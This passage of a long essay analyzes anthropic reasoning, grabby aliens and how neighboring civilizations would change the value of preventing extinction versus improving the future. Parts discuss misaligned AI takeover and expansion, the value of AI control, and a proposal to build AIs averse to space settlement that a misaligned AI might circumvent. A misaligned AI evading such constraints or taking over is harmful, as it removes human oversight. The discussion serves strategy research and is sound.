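Finnveden agreed that he had little confidence in the exact value of *f*. He had more confidence in his estimate of how space would be divided, because many of the errors cancel. If ships were ten times faster, civilizations could have reached us from a thousand times as many planets, so the empty sky would imply that civilizations are a thousand times rarer. But each could also reach a thousand times as much space, so everyone's share would be the same. He estimated that aliens would occupy an average of between 30% and 95% of the space in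 our absence. He was still unsure mainly about whether travel between galaxies is possible, and whether life might have become much more common suddenly and late.

### Slow ships and poor prospects

SIA also has implications for our own future. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, ask how SIA should change our estimates of how likely a civilization at our stage is to expand between galaxies and how fast it could expand. They find that SIA divides the probability of each hypothesis by that hypothesis's values for the chance of expanding and the cube of the speed, then rescales the results to add up to one.

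Expanding civilizations use up the places where civilizations like ours could arise. If the share that expands is halved, civilizations at our stage can be twice as common before space fills up. Speed is cubed because this limit depends on the volume that expanding civilizations take.

SIA can shift beliefs drastically. Someone who thinks top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed are equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the slower one. Someone evenly split between a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding should become 99% sure of the lower chance.

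Astronomers could undo the conclusion about speed by searching for other civilizations and finding none. If expansion were slow and civilizations common, many of them should be visible. If a perfect survey found none, the estimate of speed would return to its starting point. If a survey that could detect half of them found none, the 99.9% would fall to about 63%. Olson and Ord leave open how many of these civilizations existing surveys should have detected, so it is unclear how strong the prediction still is.

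No survey would improve the estimate of our prospects. Only starting to expand would, and by then the estimate would no longer be useful. SIA raises the estimated difficulty of every independent obstacle that all civilizations at our stage have to pass, including the ones that kill them, so we can't assume that the other civilizations simply prefer to stay home.

Like a high ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations, this makes staying home and extinction without a successor more likely, but not misaligned expansion.

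Sandberg and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same absence of visible aliens. How often life begins is much more uncertain than how long civilizations last, so they take evidence that civilizations are rare mostly as evidence that life seldom begins. Under SIA, civilizations like ours are common, which largely rules out that explanation and implies that something stops them later.

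Finnveden doubts that the gloomy forecast should change what people do, at least if they want to maximize total welfare over the long run. If hardly any civilizations expand, there could be a vast number like ours, each controlling one solar system, whereas if many expand, there are far fewer like ours but each controls far more. The difference in their number and the difference in how much each controls roughly cancel, so he would go back to the probabilities he had before considering anthropics.

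### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do an experiment that would decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

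The rule that seems absurd when it settles physics this way also produces Finnveden's factor of ten billion. Olson and Ord's result is even more awkward, since it uses our existence to predict the performance of spacecraft. They accept this consequence and propose to test it. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to another star, was aiming for 20% of light speed. Someone who accepts SIA should expect it to run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel comes to look practical, that would discredit both the prediction about speed and the warning about extinction.

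Armstrong's ADT avoids part of the problem. Someone who uses it doesn't have to tell the physicists that the theory with more observers is true, so they still have a reason to do their experiment. But if that theory is true, far more people face the same choice, so a person who cares about everyone's total welfare should give that possibility more weight. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence may have to act on different pictures of the universe because they have different ethics.

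### SSA has strong opinions too

The Center on Long-Term Risk compared these approaches in its extension of the grabby aliens model. The extended model's eight uncertain parameters cover how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, how long planets stay habitable, and how civilizations expand. The evidence is today's date, how long Earth has been and will remain habitable, and the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. The table shows the resulting weight on our being alone in the observable universe for three starting points.

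| Approach | Life probably common at the outset | Middle | Life probably rare at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| ADT, total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, civilizations not yet grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The ADT rows show how far to act as if we were alone, which may differ from how likely we think it is that we are. The choice of anthropic theory matters far more than the starting point. On SIA, or on ADT with total welfare, other civilizations will fill much of the space that Earth leaves free, so the ranking of Earth's outcomes depends on what they would do with it. On the other three approaches, most of that space probably stays empty, and the usual ranking still holds.

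The SSA rows contradict Hanson and colleagues, whose argument implicitly uses SSA with the reference class of civilizations that aren't yet grabby. SSA favors hypotheses on which our date is typical. Our date would be typical if there were grabby civilizations, but also if planets around small, long-lived stars were barren. In the Center's model, SSA usually gives more support to the barren planets hypothesis.

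SSA can make even a very unlikely hypothesis more likely than not. In one version, the hypothesis that no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years started with a probability of 0.3%, and SSA raised it to 55%. A philosopher who told astronomers to expect barren red dwarf planets on these grounds would also sound fairly presumptuous.

The Center concludes that SSA would favor neighbors if we knew such planets could support advanced life, but this reversal is less clear from its own figures. When it assumed that some planets last at least 30 billion years and spread its starting estimates evenly, it still found a 59% chance that we are alone. That chance fell to 40% when it assumed we know only that we aren't inside anyone's territory. On SIA, neighbors are almost certain whatever astronomers learn about red dwarfs.

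### Does the grabby model mix its assumptions?

The Center also accuses Hanson and colleagues of changing reference class partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps partly from how much habitable time Earth has left, which treats us as typical of observers on planets that last about as long as Earth. They then say humanity is early compared with all advanced life, including life on planets that last far longer.

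If we use the narrower class throughout, several hard steps are plausible, but we aren't particularly early, because star formation is declining and planets like Earth will produce all their civilizations within about 50 billion years. If we use the wider class throughout and long-lived planets are habitable, our date favors very few hard steps, because more steps would put a larger share of observers on those planets. Either way, much of the puzzle that grabby civilizations were meant to solve disappears.

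This is a serious problem for estimating hard steps from Earth's remaining time, but it doesn't refute the whole model. Biologists might find independent evidence for several hard steps, and astronomers might find that planets around red dwarfs can support complex life. Humanity would then look early without any switch between classes, and a deadline would be a good explanation.

A related objection is that the model counts civilizations but leaves out the populations of grabby ones. If those civilizations contain observers, nearly all observers live in them, and it is very surprising that we don't. Hanson answers that we are bound to be unusual in some respects, and no theory can explain them all. That is true, but it leaves unclear why our early date needs explaining and our small population doesn't.

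### Believing in one world and acting for another

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two worlds in detail. The first is the one, out of a million simulated worlds, that makes our observations most likely under both SIA and SSA. Someone using ADT to maximize total welfare should act as if they lived in the second.

| | World that best predicts what we see | World most worth acting for |
|---|---|---|
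| Hard steps | 5 | 8 |
| Share of civilizations at our stage that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Grabby civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Earth's share of its future light cone, if it expands | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until another is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

In the crowded world, civilizations like ours are common, so under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it gets high credence. But few of these civilizations ever expand, and those that do get very little space. The emptier world has fewer people in our position, and each has much more influence over the future.

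The weight that the Center gives to each world for total welfare is

> prior probability × number of civilizations like ours that become grabby × space each one gets.

As a rough check, multiplying the number of grabby civilizations by Earth's share gives 7 for the crowded world and 46.5 for the emptier one. If the two worlds started out equally probable, and the same proportion of civilizations in each were like ours, the emptier one would matter between six and seven times as much. Someone who accepts SIA should reach the same decision by multiplying their credence in each world by what is at stake in it. They can believe they probably live in the crowded world and still plan for the emptier one, because more is at stake there.

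Average utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the average welfare of everyone in it, have even more reason to plan for an otherwise empty universe. Earth's descendants would determine nearly the whole average if they were the only large population, but would barely affect it if there were thousands of other civilizations. That is why ADT with average welfare puts 70–94% of its weight on our being alone.

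Trade could reverse this. In the Center's simple model, a civilization from Earth can give up resources that would have produced one unit of welfare, and a neighbor produces more or less than one unit in return. On one assumption, trades covering 37% of the territory that grabby civilizations hold would produce more welfare than was given up, and trades covering 14% would produce at least twice as much. On a more generous assumption, the figures are 90% and 82%.

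If trade is that profitable, Earth's descendants could influence far more welfare than their own territory could support, but only if they have neighbors. An average utilitarian might then reasonably act as if neighbors exist, even while thinking they probably don't. This argument assumes that trade can reach a large part of the others' territory and that people today can influence how well it goes. The Center offers it as a toy example. In a similar example, people who care about total welfare should instead act as if we are alone, provided that war between civilizations is likely enough.

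## What others would do with the space Earth leaves unused

If expanding civilizations are common, others will settle many of the galaxies that Earth never does. How much that matters depends on the counterfactual share, *q*, which is the fraction of the space Earth would reach first that others would eventually settle if Earth did not.

### Seventy percent to others, thirty percent to no one

Finnveden estimated the share by simulation. He scattered about 100,000 points through a sphere 40 billion light years in radius and let civilizations arise among them at a rate based on planet formation. He stopped at 60 billion years after the Big Bang, when hardly any planets would still be forming. Then he compared when aliens first reached each point with when ships leaving Earth now would get there.

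Under SIA, aliens reach 95% of the reachable universe first. Of the 5% that Earth's ships reach first, around 70% would later have gone to aliens, and 30% would have stayed empty. (His main run gives 64% and 36%.)

The 5% is an average over very different possibilities. At his median estimate of how common civilizations are, Earth is first to only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and aliens would eventually have reached almost all of that 0.5% if Earth hadn't. If civilizations are much rarer, Earth gets far more space, and a larger share of it would otherwise have stayed empty. These emptier possibilities account for nearly all of the 5% and are why *q* isn't close to 100%.

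The share changed surprisingly little when Finnveden varied his assumptions. It fell to 49% if habitable planets formed early and civilizations developed quickly on them, and rose to 81% if both happened late. He found that anthropic reasoning gives late planet formation about 7.5 times as much weight as his main assumption, before accounting for astronomical evidence about planets, so the 70% estimate may be slightly low.

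The 95% doesn't affect how Earth's outcomes rank. In a galaxy that aliens reach first, the same aliens live there whether Earth sends out an aligned civilization, a misaligned AI or nobody, so the value they create there cancels out. The territory Earth could take is a twentieth of what it would be in an empty universe, so all the differences between expanding and not expanding shrink by the same factor. Only the 70/30 split can change the ranking. Finnveden doubts that even the shrinkage matters much for priorities, because estimates of the size of the future already vary by tens of orders of magnitude.

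### Working the ranking

Let aligned expansion be worth 1 for each unit of space that Earth would take. Misaligned expansion is worth *m*, alien use of the same space is worth *a*, and empty space is worth 0. If humanity dies out without a successor, aliens take 70% of the space and the rest stays empty, so extinction is worth 0.7*a* per unit. Misaligned expansion is better than extinction only if *m* is greater than 0.7*a*.

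| What aliens and a misaligned AI would do | Aligned expansion | Misaligned expansion | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens do half as well as we would, the AI makes nothing of value (*a* = 0.5, *m* = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Aliens and the AI both do half as well (*a* = *m* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Aliens do some harm, the AI makes nothing of value (*a* = −0.2, *m* = 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |

If a misaligned AI would create nothing of value and aliens would use the space fairly well, misaligned expansion ranks last. If the AI would use the space as well as the aliens, misaligned expansion ranks above extinction, because the AI also uses the 30% that nobody else would have reached. If aliens would do more harm than good, extinction ranks last, and even an AI that creates nothing of value does some good by keeping aliens out of the galaxies it occupies.

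Aligned expansion ranks first in all three cases. Extinction would rank higher only if aliens made at least 1.43 times as much value per galaxy as a civilization whose goals humans endorse.

Staying home scores 0.7*a* plus the value of one solar system. Even a twentieth of the stars within reach is at least 5 × 10¹⁹ stars, so on this measure a flourishing solar system adds at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the score. Staying home therefore always ranks just above extinction. It came second in an empty universe, but once others can use the space, it ranks below misaligned expansion if the AI is as good as the aliens or if the aliens do harm.

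Many people will find that absurd, since it ranks billions of good lives on Earth below a future in which an AI killed everyone. Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, raises a similar objection in a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025). He imagines a large, very happy population that has ended war and restored the natural world, but never leaves the solar system and dies out with the Sun in about five billion years. If value grows in proportion to resources, and some 10²² stars are within reach, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what was possible. A one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than the certainty of this society. MacAskill rejects both conclusions. He adds that views on which extra resources matter less and less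 also have serious problems, and that he isn't happy with any view.

If he is right about the solar system, staying home should score much closer to aligned expansion than to extinction. The scores for extinction and misaligned expansion would also change, because both come from multiplying value by the amount of space.

### What Finnveden concludes about priorities

People can try to make it more likely that life from Earth survives long enough to expand (*p*), or try to make its expansion better (*v*). In Finnveden's formula, *sp*(*v* − *qa*), the benefit of raising *p* is proportional to *v* − *qa*, so it shrinks if aliens would make good use of the space. The benefit of raising *v* is proportional to *sp*, so aliens affect it only by changing how much space Earth gets.

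Using 64% for *q*, he works out how much preventing extinction is worth compared with a case in which what aliens do has no value either way:

| Value aliens make per unit of space | Worth of preventing extinction |
|---|---|
| As much good as Earth's descendants | 36% |
| Half as much good | About 70% |
| None | 100% |
| As much harm as Earth's descendants do good | 164% |

Expecting aliens to do good is therefore some reason to prefer improving the future to preventing extinction, and expecting them to do harm is some reason for the opposite preference. People who expect any expansion to cause more suffering than happiness would usually prefer that Earth never expand. But if aliens would be more than about one and a half times as bad as Earth's descendants, then on this view Earth should expand to keep them out.

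Finnveden applies this only to extinction risks that don't come from AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A misaligned AI would probably also expand into space, so alignment work mostly changes what happens to the space, not whether anyone from Earth takes it.

Because AI may be misaligned, expansion from Earth could be worth less on average than extinction. Suppose that expansion has a chance *x* of being aligned, and that a misaligned AI would make nothing of value. Expansion is then worth *x* on average, and extinction is worth 0.7*a*. If aliens would do half as well as an aligned civilization (*a* = 0.5), expansion is worth more only if *x* is above 35%. In an empty universe, any chance of alignment would make expansion worth more. The comparison leaves out the deaths of everyone killed in the extinction, and its value for *a* is little more than a guess. But it shows why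 the existence of neighbors makes alignment more important relative to survival.

### The saturation hypothesis

The researcher Maxime Riché develops this idea in a series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). His saturation hypothesis is that people should act as if civilizations will eventually claim most of these resources whether or not humanity joins them. His best guess is that other civilizations would claim at least 84% of what Earth's descendants would have had.

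He took this figure from a chart in the Center on Long-Term Risk's extension of the grabby aliens model rather than running a new simulation. The chart shows how much of the space Earth could take would otherwise stay empty, weighted as someone using ADT to maximize total welfare would weight it. By eye, he put the average at about 18%. Measuring areas on the chart in pixels gave 16%, which leaves 84% that others would recover. His cautious alternative, 64%, comes from Finnveden's main run. The gap between 84% and 64% indicates the uncertainty better than the precision of either figure does.

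Both depend on how you should account for distant copies of yourself. In a large enough universe, exact copies of you face the same choice and will choose as you do. Under causal decision theory you count only what your own act causes, while under evidential decision theory you count everything your act is evidence for, including what the copies will do. Copies of you are more numerous where civilizations are common, so counting their effects gives crowded worlds more weight. If the copies' effects are not counted, Riché finds the saturation hypothesis mostly wrong. The recovered share is then no more than about 50% in the Center's model, and no more than 1% under Finnveden's starting assumptions, which made life extremely rare.

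Someone who rejects evidential decision theory but accepts SIA should still act on figures like Riché's, because SIA gives crowded worlds the same extra weight as evidential decision theory does. Only people who reject both can ignore the 84%.

Riché also suggests that his estimate is too low because our choices are probably correlated with those of many civilizations, not only exact copies of ours. This creates a difficulty for his argument, because if our neighbors reason as we do, a decision here to worry less about extinction is evidence that they will also worry less, and some of them will not survive to fill the space we leave. Exact copies don't raise this problem because they are so rare that they would almost never be our neighbors. His calculations assume no correlation between civilizations within reach of each other.

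### From saturation to priorities

To see what saturation would do to priorities, he uses a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that intelligence from Earth expands, *x* the chance that the expansion is aligned if it happens, and *C* the value of leaving the space to others. Aligned expansion is worth 1 and misaligned expansion 0, so the expected value of the future is

> *px* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

He sets *C* at 75% of *x*, multiplying the 84% by a guess that aliens would make 90% as much value per unit of resources as Earth's descendants would on average. In his optimistic scenario, humanity has an even chance of aligning its AI. An aligned AI certainly expands, and a misaligned one has an even chance of expanding. That makes *p* = 0.75, *x* = 0.67 and *C* = 0.5. The table shows how much the future gains for each unit of probability that people shift.

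| Effort | If space would otherwise stay empty | If others would recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Making expansion more likely, with the same chance that it is aligned | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Turning misaligned expansion into aligned expansion | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.5 |

Preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its long-run value, while alignment loses none. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space goes from having no value to being half as valuable as alignment. These figures are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and the model leaves out how hard it would be to change each probability.

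Riché concludes that people who want to improve the very long run should give much less priority to nuclear and biological risks. By his count, Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this area, gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants by value to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. The argument wouldn't weaken the ordinary case for preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war, which is that either would kill people who are alive now.

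He also thinks that some work on AI safety could be less valuable than it looks. AI control, for example, tries to get useful and safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. It would mostly restrain weak, early systems, which are the most likely to destroy humanity without being able to spread afterwards. In his view, stopping such a system is worth less than stopping one that would also take the galaxies. Stopping it could even do harm if that only made room for a later misaligned AI that did spread, though he considers this unlikely. He also lists getting early systems to do alignment research as a purpose of control, and saturation does not make that less valuable.

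### Building AI that fails without expanding

Riché uses the name Plan B for work that tries to make the future better on the assumption that alignment fails. Part of this work is keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space. Developers would also try to keep the systems corrigible, meaning willing to let people change their goals. If alignment succeeded, people could then remove the preference and expand. If it failed and the AI took over, it would stay near the Sun and leave the galaxies to other civilizations.

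In the case with worthless AI and fairly good aliens, keeping the AI at home would raise the score of a failed alignment attempt from 0 to 0.35. It would lower the score in the other two cases in the table of rankings, from 0.5 to 0.35 if the AI would use space as well as aliens would, and from 0 to −0.14 if aliens would do harm. The proposal makes sense only for someone fairly confident that *m* is less than 0.7*a*.

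Riché is confident of this because he doesn't think a misaligned AI is comparable to a random alien civilization. Aliens may have aligned their own AI with good values, whereas a misaligned AI is by definition the result of failed alignment. That is a good reason to expect *m* to be lower than *a*, but it doesn't show that *m* is zero. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill puts the chance of many conscious AIs existing after an AI takeover at 80% or more. Their lives could be good or bad. Greg Colbourn, a donor who advocates a global pause in AI development, expects the AI to have no consciousness at all.

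The method may also fail when it is needed, because training that leaves an AI misaligned, without the goals its developers intended, may also fail to give it an aversion to space. An AI that seeks resources for almost any purpose would have a strong reason to get around the aversion. Riché argues that a misaligned AI might well fail to spread anyway. An AI needs less capability to destroy humanity than to also survive without it, particularly if the AI still depends on people for manual work. Developers are also likely to train AI systems not to value their own survival, although he concedes that this training may not have worked on a misaligned AI.

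Plan B does nothing for people alive at the time, because an AI that kills everyone is equally bad for them whether or not it then expands into space.

### Would total extinction really happen?

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), which asked whether extra effort should go into reducing the chance of our extinction or into making futures in which we survive more valuable. MacAskill asked participants to distinguish human extinction from total extinction, which leaves no successor. Under this distinction, most alignment work counts as improving the future, even if someone does it mainly to stop AI from killing everyone.

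Total extinction may be fairly unlikely. MacAskill puts the chance that events this century make it inevitable at 1% to 5%. Finn Moorhouse, who took part in the discussion, puts the chance that all intelligence from Earth literally goes extinct this century at much less than 1%, because he can hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI behind.

If humans died out, another species might develop technology and expand into space in our place before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Riché thinks this could raise the share of resources recovered well above 84%, even if there are no aliens. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks such a replacement is improbable, because he doubts that evolution would again produce the human ability to build up technology by passing knowledge from one generation to the next. He thinks an engineered pandemic is perhaps the most important route to total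 extinction, because it could kill every human and leave neither an AI nor a species likely to replace us.

MacAskill had earlier described a scenario in which others were much more likely to use the space. In a 2023 exchange that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, he said one could reasonably believe there was a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after us, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the same star systems. If those chances are independent, the space would have only a 1% chance of going unused after human extinction. Preventing extinction would then matter almost entirely because it affects who uses the space.

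### A factor of ten, and the chance that we are alone

In the symposium, MacAskill told Riché that neighboring civilizations had for some time been one of his reasons for favoring work on the quality of the future. But he questioned whether they could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that they couldn't on present estimates, though they could if another civilization would quickly replace us on Earth, or if intelligent life turned out to be much more common, for example around red dwarfs.

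A factor of ten matters more in some comparisons than in others. Someone who thinks preventing extinction is worth 10²⁰ lives will not drop it for an ordinary cause because the figure falls to 10¹⁹. But someone choosing between pandemic prevention and alignment may have thought them about equally valuable, in which case even a factor of two or three could change the decision. MacAskill also doubts that we should treat aliens as average versions of ourselves while believing we can make our own future much better or worse.

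Ord replied to MacAskill in the 2023 exchange that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. This possibility lowers *q* a lot, because a civilization with no rivals gets much more space. Suppose someone who weights possibilities by ordinary probability, without SIA or copies, gives a 50% chance to an empty universe and a 50% chance to Finnveden's crowded one. Earth would take the whole reachable universe in the first case and 5% of it in the second, for an average of 52.5%. In the crowded case, aliens would otherwise have taken 70% of Earth's 5%, which is 1.75% of the reachable universe when averaged over both cases. So *q* is about 3%, not the 35% that a simple average of 0% and 70% would give. Even with only a 10% chance that we are alone, *q* is about 22%.

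With *q* at 3%, alien neighbors make almost no difference to the value of preventing extinction. If aliens would do some good and a misaligned AI would do none, extinction ranks only slightly above misaligned expansion. Misaligned expansion would rank higher if the AI used its galaxies even a twentieth as well as aliens would.

### If the first to arrive can't keep what it holds

All of these rankings assume that a civilization keeps any galaxy it reaches first. There is some reason to think it would, since star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill lists this possibility among the main ways the future could become permanently fixed.

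Suppose instead that later arrivals always take over. Aliens would then settle 70% of Earth's territory whatever Earth did, ending Earth's influence there. An aligned civilization would still make good use of each galaxy until the aliens arrived. A worthless misaligned AI would waste each galaxy until then, but the galaxies would also be wasted after extinction, and the aliens would later do the same good in either case. Misaligned expansion would therefore tie with extinction instead of ranking below it, and keeping the AI at home would gain nothing. So the case for Plan B requires both aliens who would do good and a misaligned AI strong enough to keep them out.

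The delay before others arrive matters even if territory never changes hands, because an unused galaxy loses resources over time. Riché guesses from the Center's results that the delay would range from zero at the edges of Earth's territory to 40 billion years or more elsewhere. Many stars like the Sun would burn out before anyone used them, which he thinks might lower his 84% to 79%. The loss would be smaller if civilizations can use hydrogen gas that hasn't yet formed stars, and smaller still if they can use dark matter or dark energy.

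## Whether alien civilizations would use space well

The ranking of the lower three outcomes depends on *a*, the value aliens would create per unit of space. Nobody has observed any aliens, so our own species is the only evidence, and it is mixed. In a 2021 essay quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans, and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide, rapidly expanded factory farming, and shown more deliberate aggression than any other primate. He thinks no argument about whether aliens would do better or worse than humans is likely to be robust.

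### Assuming that humanity is average

Riché starts from this ignorance. His similarity hypothesis is that a civilization from Earth would create about as much value per unit of resources, in expectation, as other expanding civilizations. He argues that if nothing we know sets us apart, we should treat ourselves as typical. In a later post, *The convergent path to the stars*, he adds that we can predict very little about the far future from what humans are like now, so we would have to find that humanity is strongly abnormal before expecting its descendants to do much better or worse than aliens. MacAskill, in his 2023 exchange with Ord, also thought it reasonable to hold that alien civilizations would have similar value to ours.

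The hypothesis compares averages, and Earth's average includes the futures in which alignment fails. Suppose expansion from Earth has an even chance of being aligned, and a misaligned AI would make nothing of value. If aligned expansion is worth 1 per unit of space, Earth's average is 0.5, and aliens just like us have the same average. If they would recover 70% of the space, extinction is again worth 0.35, which is between misaligned expansion at 0 and aligned expansion at 1.

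Maxwell Tabarrok concluded in 2022 that if evidence suggests intelligent life is common, people with a wide moral circle should worry less about protecting humanity from every existential risk and accept more volatile paths when their expected value is higher. On the same figures, a gamble with an even chance of aligned expansion or extinction is worth 0.5 in an empty universe, less than a safe but mediocre future worth 0.6. With neighbors, the gamble is worth 0.675, so it is better than the safe future. But if losing means a worthless misaligned AI that holds on to the space, the gamble is still worth only 0.5, so neighbors don't strengthen the case for risking misalignment.

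Riché lists several reasons from earlier discussions to doubt that humanity is average, but does not endorse them. Humans may be unusually compassionate among Earth's animals. Because we are sentient, we may be more likely than other civilizations to fill space with sentient minds, which could mean more happiness or more suffering. We are also probably biased toward valuing ourselves.

These arguments support different conclusions but don't necessarily cancel. Finnveden expects less of aliens because they are less likely to share a human evaluator's values, and the other side has no corresponding argument. Riché accepts that the hypothesis would fail for someone who cares only about their own precise values, who thinks alien values vary much more than human ones, and who expects alignment to succeed.

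Another objection is that people alive today can steer only Earth's future. That would matter little if most futures were about equally good, but the best ones may be far better than the middling ones. Suppose that one civilization in ten achieves a future worth 100 and the rest achieve futures worth 1, for an average of 10.9. If people here could raise Earth's chance of the better future to one in five, its expected value would be 20.8, nearly twice the average for alien civilizations.

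However, aliens presumably try to steer their futures too, and the one-in-ten success rate already includes their efforts. Earth would beat the average only if humans tried harder than the typical civilization or were better at it. The objection is therefore a strong argument for working to improve the quality of the future, which Riché already recommends. It supports preserving humanity over its neighbors only to the extent that this work is likely to succeed.

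### What would make alien values resemble ours

People who expect alien values to be nothing like ours often argue that the range of possible values is enormous and that intelligence is compatible with almost any of them. Riché replies that the only aliens who matter are the small group within each civilization that most affects what it does with space. He calls this group the civilization's shapers. On Earth, they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power is less concentrated.

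He argues that shapers are the winners of a long series of contests. Life based on carbon and water probably produces expanding civilizations sooner and more often than life based on any other chemistry, so it takes most of the space. The species has to be intelligent and able to build up knowledge over generations, and its planet has to stay habitable for billions of years. It probably lives on land and hunts. Later contests favor regions with plentiful food and energy, then countries that value science and economic freedom, then companies that can sell digital products at huge scale. Each contest narrows the range of likely winners, especially when the winners are weighted by how much space their descendants take.

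This argument is more convincing about abilities than about values. We can't tell whether a species would object to creating digital minds that suffer from knowing that it is social and eats meat. Human societies all passed the same biological filters and still disagreed about slavery and the treatment of animals. The account of the later contests also relies heavily on Earth's history, so the traits it assigns to the winner are partly those of the only winner we know. Riché claims only that alien shapers are more constrained than people suppose, not that they share our morals, and he leaves the arguments against similarity for elsewhere.

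*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2015 essay in which Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, compared humans with other animals. He thought a species that took our place might be more compassionate than we are, as bonobos might be, or much less so, like chimpanzees or killer whales. On balance he expected less compassion, because humans value compassion a great deal and a random species probably values something else more. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that a species would have to learn to cooperate before it could settle space, so those that succeed should be more moral or peaceful. Tomasik answered that authoritarian rule or strong loyalty within a group could also keep the peace.

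Tomasik's answer seems right. A further problem is that cooperation mostly protects those who have something to offer or could fight back. A civilization's powerful members could cooperate thoroughly with each other and still treat its equivalents of farmed animals terribly.

Values might also converge through reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that future agents who care about moral reflection will be better placed for it than we are, with more intelligence, knowledge, and time. If careful reflection leads to the same conclusions wherever it starts, aliens and humans who reflect carefully would end up agreeing. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would help explain such agreement.

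But civilizations would have to discover those truths and act on them. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler doubts that they would, because he sees no reason to think that values in line with a moral truth would be more competitive than values that favor expansion.

Even if aliens are likely to converge on our values, we should expect humans to use space somewhat better by human standards. If aliens have an 80% chance of reaching the values we would reach on reflection, and would otherwise make nothing we care about, the expected value of their using space is 80% of the value of our using it. This assumes that humans reflect well and stay in control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that human values may depend on where reflection starts, or may simply drift. The values of digital descendants could drift particularly far and fast, since human brain structure would no longer limit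 how much they change.

### Selection for values that favor expansion

Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources, but some goals give a stronger reason than others. A civilization that values spreading for its own sake will probably spread faster than one that worries about polluting space. Buhler concludes that, other things being equal, we should expect the civilizations holding the most territory to have values that favor expansion. He considers this trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is.

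Selection can happen within a civilization. Hanson argued in 1998 that settlers far out on an expanding frontier, with no property rights in the unclaimed territory ahead, would come to value mainly whatever keeps them at the front, because those who stopped to do anything else would fall behind. Hanson has also called the present a "dream time", in which many people can get by while valuing or believing nearly anything. Buhler thinks that agents competing to settle space probably won't have that freedom.

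Selection can also happen between civilizations, since those that expand more eagerly get more space. Buhler thinks this effect is much weaker than selection within a civilization, where there is far more room for competition between values. If a civilization fixed its values permanently before the race for space began, only selection between civilizations would remain.

A rough calculation supports his view of the effect between civilizations. On the grabby aliens model, a civilization from Earth would meet another after about 200 million years at the earliest. If it first spent a million years deciding what to do, it would lose at most half a percent of its expansion time. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, it would lose at most about 1.5% of its territory. Caution therefore loses a civilization little territory, unless it makes the civilization permanently slower or unwilling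 to expand at all. One of Buhler's commenters similarly argues that if efficient propulsion is possible, even mildly expansionist civilizations could travel at close to the speed of light, and the most fanatical could barely go faster.

The selection effect may also be weak because agents with gentler values could settle space first and pursue those values afterwards. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who wanted to create as many rich, happy lives as possible would expand almost as readily as "locusts" that wanted only to expand. Buhler finds this argument thought-provoking but far from unassailable. The argument works best when expansion itself does no harm. Another commenter imagines that the most advanced technology can be developed only by creating processes that suffer, in which case civilizations that refused to create them would be overtaken by those that didn't care.

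Buhler thinks selection may therefore leave the most powerful civilizations caring little about suffering. Someone who wants to reduce suffering has to expand carefully and may wonder whether to expand at all, a worry that someone who only wants more of something good doesn't have. If Buhler is right, *a* would be lower for people who give suffering a lot of weight.

But the same selection would operate on Earth's descendants, so if Buhler's argument is right and humanity has a big future, our successors will also favor expansion more than we do. That is a reason to lower *v*, the value of expansion from Earth, as well as *a*, and to expect humans and aliens to be more alike. The argument would favor humans only if they were more likely than aliens to lock in good values early, or to prevent a race in which those values lose.

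Buhler thinks the race would happen only if AI systems stay roughly under their creators' control and nobody has permanently fixed the systems' values. Rival groups could then use AI to pursue expansion, and the less scrupulous would tend to win. One commenter thinks this selection is fairly weak, because the people now trying to control AGI are more power-seeking than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replies that nobody has started settling space yet, so today's competition is weak evidence of how intense the later race would be.

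### When the settlers are escaped AIs

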